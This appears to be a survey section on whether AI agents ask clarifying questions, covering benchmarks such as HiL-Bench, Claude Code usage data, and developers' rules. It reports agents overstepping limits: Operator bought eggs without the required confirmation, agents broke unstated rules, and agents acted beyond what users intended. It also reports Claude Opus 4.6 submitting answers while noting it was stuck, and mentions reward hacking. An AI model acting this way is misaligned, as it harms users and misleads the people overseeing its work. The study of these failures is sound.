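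A second experiment tested whether the models could tell when to ask. Each model received a full or shortened report, with a prompt that either merely allowed questions or called them critical to success. The table shows the share of shortened reports on which the model failed to ask and the share of full reports on which it asked needlessly.

| Model | Allowed to ask: missed | Allowed to ask: needless | Strongly encouraged: missed | Strongly encouraged: needless |
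|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts when encouraged to ask. Llama 3.1 began asking about almost everything, DeepSeek-v2 asked less, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted questions only in the first three turns of each run, so a later question would be recorded as a miss.

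The models also differed in what they asked when they had to ask questions. The two Claude Sonnet models read the code first, then asked the user roughly four questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked six and got about the same amount of information. DeepSeek-v2 often wasted turns asking about details of the code that the person reporting a fault wouldn't know.

### Measuring questions with Ask-F1

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) penalises agents for unnecessary questions as well as missed ones, because an agent could do well on a test that counted only missed questions by asking constantly. Trained annotators planted 1,131 gaps in its 300 tasks, half of which are in software and half in writing database queries. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, such as the threshold for a quick pit stop, 36% are ambiguities, such as which countries count as the Middle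 East, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

The agent can ask questions of a simulated colleague, a language model that has a list of the gaps. If a question is about one of the gaps, the colleague answers it. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

Agents find most of these gaps only by working on the task. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description and the colleague.

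The score, Ask-F1, combines two shares. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were relevant, and recall is the share of the gaps that it resolved. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of the gaps. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas the ordinary average of precision and recall is 44%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

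Ask-F1 is a poor guide to whether an agent will finish the task. An agent that resolves one of five gaps with a single question has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, for an Ask-F1 of 33%. An agent that resolves all five gaps with 50 questions scores only 18%. In HiL-Bench, an agent must resolve every gap to pass, so only the second agent can succeed. The ask-or-act rule would also favour the second agent if the finished task is worth more than the burden of 49 extra questions.

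### How four models did on HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues therefore report pass rates alongside Ask-F1. An agent passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent must ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
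| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 69% | 9% |

The two middle columns refer to the database tasks. On software tasks, no model resolved more than 36% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about common programming practice that they fall back on a standard solution, and that a missing business definition in a database is easier to notice.

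The GPT models rarely asked questions, asking between one and two per task. They usually chose the right tool but gave it wrong values because they had already settled on a false belief. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for any badge. In another, it matched "stable economic conditions" to a database column that did not exist, according to the project's notes.

Claude Opus 4.6 explored for much longer than other models, using up to five times as many tokens, and sometimes wrote that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. On database tasks where it had no way to ask, submitting while stuck accounted for 9 of the 20 failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. It may have had no other option in those cases, but the figure was still 8 of 20 when it could ask. Claude also asked unnecessary questions on software tasks, where only 26% of its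 questions were relevant.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, an average of 6.6 per task, but many were too broad to get an answer. Without the colleague, it never took the decisive step, such as running the query, in 56% of its failures with tools. With the colleague, that share fell to 18%, and most of the other failures were queries with wrong values. Claude Sonnet 4 sorted all these failures into categories, some with fewer than 20 cases, so the patterns are better evidence of how the models went wrong than of how often.

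### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better. By December 2026, the leaderboard for the test, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, showed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3% over both kinds of task, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32%, below the older GPT-5.5 at 40%.

Part of the rise in scores may not reflect better judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the original study and 38% on the leaderboard, and Scale Labs doesn't explain the difference. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained models on them. Even so, the best score has at least doubled since Opus 4.6.

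Asking remains harder for these models than programming from complete instructions. On Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of fully described software tasks, and 57% on HiL-Bench. The comparison is loose because half of HiL-Bench consists of database tasks and the two scores come from different harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions).

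The choice of harness can change the result more than a new model does. The leaderboard runs use a research harness whose prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial harnesses with their default instructions. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, passed 7% of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, passed 3%. Both have a built-in tool for asking the user but hardly used it. Some harnesses discourage or block questions once the agent moves from planning to carrying out the work.

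Stronger instructions and an extra tool for asking raised Codex's score from 7% to 53%. It asked 4.7 questions per run, up from 0.5, after being warned that it would fail if it didn't ask. Claude Code reached only 15%. It responded better to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code. That rule suits HiL-Bench, where the answer is never in the code, but in ordinary work it would make the agent ask many questions it could have answered by reading the code.

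A more selective method is to have the agent search widely for possible questions and then discard the unnecessary ones. *CONTRA* (2026) tested this with four models on programming tasks, allowing five questions per task. The method was better at balancing necessary questions against needless ones than plain prompting or Ask-or-Assume, an earlier method by Edwards and Schuster. Both leave the decision to the model, and *CONTRA* reports that they often miss necessary questions.

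### Gaps that don't stop the work

An agent that hasn't been told a rule can finish its task while breaking the rule, whereas one that hasn't been told its goal has an obvious reason to stop. Huang and colleagues tested these cases separately by writing seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and each of the other six made the goal, the context or the rules either ambiguous or missing. Five models in four harnesses attempted each version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

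| Version | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the rules were missing, agents finished as often as with complete instructions, but no run both finished and followed the rules. Agents also seldom asked questions, at an average rate over the incomplete versions of 27% in one harness and between 8% and 11% in the other three.

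Huang and colleagues did not answer agents' questions, so they estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimated success rate rose by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing and by 3 when the rules were missing. Answering the questions agents already asked would therefore help them finish some more tasks but prevent few rule violations.

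The zero in the table makes the agents look worse than they should, because the request gave no sign that a rule existed. Operator, by contrast, bought eggs even though OpenAI had told it to confirm purchases. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varies signs that a programming agent could notice, such as whether the instruction makes the action clear, whether it identifies a single target, and how much the operation could affect at once. Agents built on various models still acted on the wrong target or went beyond what the user intended.

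### When an answer comes too late

A good question can come too late to be useful. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured this in more than 6,000 runs on 84 tasks with missing information, supplying that information at fixed points without waiting for the agent to ask. In one task, the user wanted a data file suitable for spreadsheets, and all the models chose JSON, a format meant for programs. An early message that the user wanted CSV, a simple table format, fixed this at once. When the message came halfway through, two of three models had to throw away three to five actions. When it came 90% of the way through, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

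The table shows pass rates in two of the study's three sets of tasks. As before, a task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. "Inputs" are the data or files the agent should use. The percentages along the top are fractions of the number of steps the agent needed with complete instructions.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
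|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tasks with tools | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Inputs, short tasks with tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, software tasks | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Inputs, software tasks | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

The study concludes that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, that clarifying inputs keeps its value until about 50%, and that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Its figures support a weaker conclusion. On the short tasks, the gain from clarifying the goal fell from 38 points at 10% of the work to 10 points at 30%, and the gain from clarifying inputs fell from 13 points to 3, so both lost about three quarters of their value over that period.

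Late answers clearly did harm in only one row, where agents given inputs at 90% did 8 points worse than agents never given them. That row covers 28 combinations of task and model, so 8 points is about two combinations. On software tasks, even the latest answers were better than none. The third set, simulated office work, was too hard to show much, because agents passed at most 29% of the tasks even with complete instructions. Earlier answers were generally more useful, but how fast answers lost value depended on the task.

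In a separate part of the study, three models worked on the office tasks and could ask a simulated user questions. The prompt warned them that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude asked its first halfway through. Claude asked less often but completed 11% of its sessions successfully, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2. That difference may be due more to the models' other abilities than to their questions.

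### Users who reveal requirements gradually

Real users often discover what they want by looking at a draft. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user who behaves this way, modelled on experienced developers in records of real programming sessions. The simulated user opens with a short, vague request, inspects the agent's files after each message and adds requirements one at a time. Each of the 75 software tasks also has a fully described version, which is graded with the same checks.

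Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the tasks in the fully described version and 27% in the gradual version. GPT-5.5 fell from 48% to 25%, and in the gradual version it took nearly four times as many steps and cost $9.84 per task instead of $2.78. Weaker models dropped less, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 going from 21% to 19%. The smaller differences could be due to chance, because there were only 75 tasks and the fully described version was run once.

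Failure to ask explains only part of this drop. GPT-5.5 assigned causes to 287 failed runs and attributed about 14% to bad assumptions or misunderstandings. It attributed about a third to programming errors and about another third to the agent forgetting requirements it had been told. In another 12%, the simulated user never mentioned the requirement, which is a fault in the test.

Results with a more forthcoming user support this reading. When the simulated user gave the requirements as soon as the agent asked, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved 29% of the tasks, still far below their results with complete instructions. A better question at the start would therefore not have closed most of the gap. The agents also had trouble keeping track of requirements over a long exchange.

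### Do planted gaps exaggerate the problem?

Critics can object that these tests are designed so that guessing fails. HiL-Bench's annotators could leave only gaps whose answers an agent could neither guess nor find. They excluded a missing network port, for example, if an experienced developer would assume the usual one. Trinh and colleagues then kept only tasks that the reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking. The benchmark's near-zero pass rates without questions therefore result from how its tasks were selected and can't show how often guesses fail in ordinary work.

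The drop is steeper because tasks often have several gaps. The database tasks have four on average, and an agent has to resolve them all. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of gaps. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each gap independently would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, close to Claude's measured pass rate of 39%. With only one gap per task, the same agent would resolve it at least once in three attempts 94% of the time. This calculation overstates the agent's chances, because an agent that overlooks a gap once will probably overlook it again, but it shows that a modest rate of missed questions can cause a large fall in pass rates.

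Other gaps are easier to fill by guessing. In 19 of the 84 tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, agents could succeed despite the missing information. In the study by Raghavendra and colleagues, the best models read only a vague request and the existing code, and on some tasks they wrote plans that covered more than 80% of the requirements, although the model grading the plans was lenient. The gaps in the shortened reports in *Ambig-SWE* are more severe. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared these reports with incomplete reports written by people and found that the real ones contained more code snippets and error messages.

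The objection is weaker against the results on whether agents ask. An agent ought to ask when it can't guess or look up an answer, and GPT-5.4 resolved only 23% of such gaps on the database tasks. The experiment that mixed full and shortened reports also included cases where the agent shouldn't ask, so a model couldn't do well by asking every time. Most models failed to distinguish the full reports from the shortened ones.

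Some features of the tests make agents look better than they would be in use. The simulated user is always available and usually knows the answer, as in the medical tests. Models may also have seen the tests' public software projects during training. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder filled gaps from its own knowledge, which it couldn't do with a company's private code. Like some of the chatbot tests, these tests also count every failed task equally, whatever the stakes.

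## How often deployed systems ask, and what their developers tell them to do

Records of ordinary use show how often a system asks clarifying questions when people bring it their own work, though unlike controlled tests, they don't mark which requests are missing information. Anthropic has published such figures for its programming agent, Claude Code. Developers also publish rules on when a model should ask, which show how often they intend it to.

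### Questions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but its questions increased faster than their interruptions.

A list of the study's findings on a forum of CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, reports instead that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asks more than twice as often as humans interrupt it. This and the comparison with simple tasks can both be true, but only the latter shows whether the agent asks more when the work is harder.

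People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Claude Code asked questions more often than people interrupted it, so its questions probably ended at least 5% of turns.

Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features may also affect the count, such as Plan Mode, in which the agent agrees on a plan with the user before changing anything. If people use Plan Mode mainly for large jobs, that alone would produce more questions on complex tasks.

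The study also lists common reasons Claude stopped itself. The right-hand column matches each reason to the closest of the four ways of checking with a person.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | Closest way of checking |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Clarifying question |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Clarifying question |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Clarifying question |
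| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Handing over |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Confirmation request |

Only about one stop in eight concerned a vague or incomplete request. The largest group, choices between approaches, could include both questions worth asking the user, such as which database a project should use, and questions the agent could have settled alone, such as what to name a temporary file.

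People interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Some of these must be failures to ask, since the user knew something that the agent needed and had not requested. Others are plain errors that the user corrected. Users also interrupt only over gaps they notice while the agent is working. Geoffrey Fowler couldn't have interrupted Operator when it bought the eggs, because he had walked away from his computer.

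In this study, Claude read each stop with the surrounding session and grouped similar reasons for stopping. The researchers then merged some groups and edited their names, but privacy rules kept them from inspecting the sessions by hand. Claude may also be biased toward finding a sensible reason when it judges why another copy of itself stopped.

Claude Code is mostly a tool for programmers, and the sessions all had a user present. Anthropic's data on agents that its customers built shows a different pattern. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of those on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. People seem to supervise these agents less closely on harder work, and the study doesn't show whether the agents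 compensate by asking more. About 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

### Decisions the agent makes for itself

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

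Claude therefore made about 30% of the planning decisions, which are the kind users are most likely to have views on. Many users were probably happy to leave these decisions to Claude. A person who writes "fix the login page" may not care about the method as long as people can log in. The figure measures how often Claude could have guessed wrong, but not how often it did.

Claude took about ten actions per user message on average. It took about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user kept control of the details. A wrong assumption can therefore affect more work when Claude makes more of the decisions.

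The study also rated users' expertise in the task, partly by how precisely they gave directions. Sessions with novices reached verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher, after adjustment for the kind of work and its estimated value. Novices probably leave more out of their requests, so better questions might help them most. The study can't test this, because novices may also be worse at answering questions and at recognising a bad result.

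### Asking at the moments when people would

Usage data from one product can't show whether its rate of asking is high or low. Two studies use human conversation as the standard and count acts such as clarifying, acknowledging and following up, which are grounding acts in Clark and Brennan's sense.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compared turns written by models with what people had said in the same conversations. In emotional-support conversations, most of the OpenAI models tested used fewer grounding acts than the people did, and the gap was larger for newer models. The models also rarely used grounding acts at the same points as the people, with agreement below 0.2, where 0 is chance.

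The older-style gpt-3.5-instruct was an exception for follow-up questions. It asked them at a rate of 29.5%, close to the 27.9% for people, and showed fair agreement with people on when to ask. Similar rates alone do not show that a model and a person ask at the same times. If each followed up in 28% of turns, but at unrelated moments, they would both do so in only about 8% of turns, and the model would miss most of the occasions on which the person asked.

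These conversations had taken place between people, and the models filled in individual turns. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) instead uses GPT-4o-mini to label the acts in conversations between people and language models. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.75 out of 1 on average against human labels from 30 conversations. It scored 0.67 on clarifications, but the sample contained only seven of them, so one or two different decisions would have changed that score considerably. Relying on such labels makes counts of how often people and chatbots clarify less certain.

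The same work includes a benchmark of 1,740 tasks. Of these, 432 call for no grounding act, so the benchmark can detect needless questions as well as missing ones.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, it tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The model should also take extra care with tool calls that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

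OpenAI's Model Spec assigns each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. An explicit instruction from the user or developer can override a user-level rule, and even hints in the context can override a guideline, the weakest kind. In the February 2025 version, "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" was a guideline, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. An instruction to keep replies short might therefore have been enough to discourage a question.

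OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that an agent given an underspecified instruction should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. It should prefer reversible actions, keep them in proportion to the goal and avoid unpleasant surprises, and balance all this against finishing the task quickly and well. These considerations resemble the ask-or-act rule, since reversibility reduces the loss from a wrong guess and delay adds to the burden of a question. OpenAI gives no formula or threshold and leaves the weighing to the model.

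Sometimes there may be nobody to ask. Developers can build OpenAI's models into their own software, where the model can't detect whether a person is present. Some of this software needs the model's output in an exact format, so a question in place of the expected data could make it fail.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. If a question is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings where it can, as Yadav and colleagues also recommend for questions about fund returns. It should check with users who might not endorse their own request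 on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed.

The new version also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A user who dictates an angry email may regret it later. The model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. An agent that softened the email without telling the user would also be guessing, even if the change was meant to help.

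Another change moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an assessment by Anthropic's Opus model that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. A separate root-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. Without that rule, an agent that suspected it was being tested might skip a check before making a real payment.

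These rules describe a target. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the models in its products don't yet fully match the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new version or accidentally teach the opposite of what the document prescribes. In OpenAI's evaluation, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. That score covers the whole document, so a model could reach it and still ask clarifying questions too rarely.

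### Anthropic's and Microsoft's rules

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models with OpenAI's rules of action. An approach based on character leaves the model more discretion over when to ask, and makes it harder for an outsider to say that a particular guess broke a rule. In the study of agent autonomy, Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same.

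Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026 and has asked for feedback on it. The code is meant to guide the models' development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

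Suppose an agent has to send a client a file by noon, but company policy blocks external sharing. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent should let the task fail rather than get around the block by uploading the file to a personal account. That is safer than guessing that the user would approve, and if the agent reports why it stopped, the user can seek an exception or send the file another way. OpenAI's new version similarly prohibits getting around a restriction by delegation or indirect action.

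A rule like this applies only when the agent knows about the restriction. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents whose instructions left out the rules usually finished the task and broke them. An agent under Microsoft's code could do the same without realising there was a restriction to work around.

The case for asking in these documents is strongest when an action is hard to undo or the user may not have thought it through. OpenAI's rules favour going ahead when a missing detail has few consequences outside the work itself. By that standard, Operator should have asked before buying eggs, since the purchase spent money. A system can usually choose the file format for a draft report without asking, because the user can request a different one.

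### Why the usage data and the tests seem to disagree

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked users questions more often than they interrupted it in real sessions, yet in *HiL-Dynamics* it passed only 3% of tasks under its default instructions and hardly used its tool for asking. Anthropic counted questions, while *HiL-Dynamics* tested whether the agent resolved gaps that it could fill only by asking. Working out what share of the gaps in real sessions Claude asked about would require knowing how many there were.

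The following invented figures show why the increase on complex tasks doesn't settle this.

| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Turns with a gap worth asking about | 50 | 200 |
| Turns in which the agent asks | 40 | 90 |
| Turns in which it asks about the gap | 30 | 60 |
| Gaps it misses | 20 | 140 |

Like Claude Code, this agent asks more than twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, and two thirds of its questions on complex tasks are useful. But it catches only 30% of the gaps on complex tasks, compared with 60% on simple ones. An agent that caught a larger share on complex tasks could show the same increase in questions, so the usage data is consistent with either agent.

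In *HiL-Dynamics*, an agent that guessed wrong failed the task, but a typical Claude Code session has about four exchanges, so the user can correct a wrong guess in the next message. Real requests may also have fewer gaps that only the user can fill. In the 100 real sessions that Liu and colleagues studied, about half of the useful requirements that users added later were ones the agent could have found in the project itself.

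Developers' rules may explain some of the low scores in the tests. An agent that writes a database query with the wrong definition of a "quick" pit stop changes nothing outside its own output. Under OpenAI's rules, an agent should fill in such details if it can control side effects. But a wrong figure in a report can do harm if someone acts on it, and a rule focused on whether an action is reversible can fail to account for that.

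Researchers could measure the missing share by marking the gaps in a sample of logged sessions, as Liu and colleagues did for requirements, and checking which ones the agent asked about. They would also need to record what happened after each wrong guess, because a guess the user corrects a minute later does much less harm than one nobody notices.

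## Why models answer when they should ask

Models may rarely ask clarifying questions for several reasons. Training may reward quick answers, benchmarks may give no credit for questions, agents may train with nobody to ask, models may not notice that information is missing, and companies may avoid interrupting their customers. An experimenter could test each cause by changing it alone and seeing whether the model asks more or less often. Researchers have done this with prompts and, in part, with preference training. The other causes are supported by argument and by experiments on a related behaviour, admitting ignorance.

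### Judging one reply at a time

Preference training usually compares two replies to the same message without considering the rest of the conversation. Suppose ten raters see the question "Who played Annie?", and six have the 1982 film in mind while four are thinking of the 2014 one. A reply that names the 1982 actress satisfies six raters immediately, whereas "Which film do you mean?" would satisfy all ten, but only one message later. The four may prefer the question, but a majority label still favours the answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that judging replies this way explains why models presume one meaning.

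Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, make the same argument and add another reason. Raters have to guess what the writer of a message wanted, and they may like long, detailed replies more than users do. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) raises a similar worry about benchmarks, which it found to be full of underspecified requests. Judges who don't know the context of such a request can give arbitrary verdicts on the replies.

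Herlihy and colleagues had a language model classify 600 messages from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. More than 23% left out critical information. For example, one person asked why a friend barely talked to them any more. GPT-4 usually answered directly, no matter how much information was missing.

They then tested whether asking first would have worked better. Simulated users wanted film recommendations that met up to four requirements, but their opening messages revealed only some of them. GPT-4 either behaved as usual or followed a prompt to ask about the most relevant factors first. The score was the share of requirements that the recommended films met. Asking scored zero on the first turn, but by the second turn it produced better recommendations than answering directly, especially when the opening message revealed at most one requirement.

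The design favoured asking, because the conversation ended as soon as GPT-4 recommended anything. A user who got a poor recommendation couldn't say so and get a better one. The simulated user also always answered GPT-4's questions. More importantly, the experiment never varied GPT-4's training, and Herlihy and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture. Their results show that GPT-4's habit worked poorly in this setting, but not what caused it.

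*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* measured how a model's use of clarifying questions changed during training. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, an open model, on example conversations, then gave it preference training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset. They saved ten versions at each stage and tested them on emotional-support conversations. Training on example conversations had no clear effect on whether the model clarified at the points where people did. As preference training went on, the model agreed less with people about when to clarify, with a correlation of −0.78.

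In the UltraFeedback preference data, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A model trained on these pairs could learn to associate questions with worse replies. But the count includes every kind of question, even a closing "Would you like to know more?", and the rejected replies may have been worse for other reasons.

The experiment is weaker evidence that preference training makes models ask less often. After preference training, clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9% of Mistral's turns and follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16%, but both changes could be chance, and clarifying questions were very rare throughout. Acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. In a separate comparison of Llama models trained on real people's preferences, grounding acts became 7% to 12% less frequent on average, and agreement with people fell by about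 40%. Preference training seems to have harmed the timing of questions more than it reduced their number.

Many developers use a reward model, a program that predicts which reply raters would prefer, to score replies during training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models are commonly biased against expressions of uncertainty, based on a test that puts a hedge in front of an answer and compares the scores. Clarifying questions also signal uncertainty, so they may be penalized too, but the test didn't include them.

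Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-reply preferences to choose between clarifying questions, then trained three base models on its choices. On a scale where 100 means recovering every user's intended answer, Llama 3 went from 31.5 to 30.9, Gemma from 28.8 to 29.5 and Llama 2 from 25.9 to 28.3. Training on questions chosen by whether they led to the right answer raised the scores to 36.5, 33.9 and 32.8, respectively. The reward model was therefore poor at selecting questions. It never had to choose between a question and an answer, so this isn't evidence that it favours answers.

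They also trained models that could either ask or answer, using labels based on how the conversation turned out. Llama 2 then asked more often, and its average number of turns rose from 1.12 to 1.56. They did not train a matching version on single-reply labels, a comparison needed to test the argument.

Preference training doesn't always discourage questions. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a method for training models to write counselling replies adds a penalty whenever it detects a new bad habit. One penalty is for replies that ask two or more questions in a single turn, which suggests that the reward model had been scoring such replies well. Counsellors are supposed to ask questions, so the effect of preference training may depend on what judges expect in a given kind of conversation.

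### Tests that give no credit for a question

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the best strategy is to guess, however unsure the model is.

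Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine of them, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though perhaps less than for a fair answer containing invented facts. They also list requests for clarification among the replies that earn nothing under right-or-wrong scoring.

They propose stating a confidence target in each question and penalising mistakes accordingly. With a target of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and not answering scores 0. A model that is 80% sure can then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 from answering, so it should not answer. As in the ask-or-act rule, the confidence a model needs to answer depends on the size of the loss.

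This scoring would remove the reward for guessing but wouldn't reward asking. A clarifying question would presumably score 0, the same as "I don't know", even if the user's reply would have led to a perfect answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory, which deals with what a model doesn't know, leaves out ambiguity in the user's request. They give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles.

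Benchmarks affect a model only if developers train it to do well on them or use them to choose between versions of it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the reward models used in training also favour guessing, because they learn raters' preference for confident, fluent answers.

Several experiments have tested the incentive by changing what models are rewarded for during training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four small open models on maths problems using reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards each correct answer. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. They then tested the models on 600 maths problems that people had judged unanswerable, many of which lacked a necessary fact.

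Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" to 30% of these problems before training and to 8% after training on solvable problems. In a second run, the experimenters replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for saying it didn't know.

| Model | "I don't know" after training on solvable problems | "I don't know" after training with 10% unanswerable problems |
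|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% |

The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems before it improved. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by 5 points or less on four of five tests and by up to 10 on the fifth.

In one example, someone writes a run of consecutive numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the problem gives the average of the rest. The original says that the run starts at 1, but the altered version leaves this out. The model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37. The model trained on the mixture worked out that many combinations would fit and replied "I don't know" rather than asking where the numbers started.

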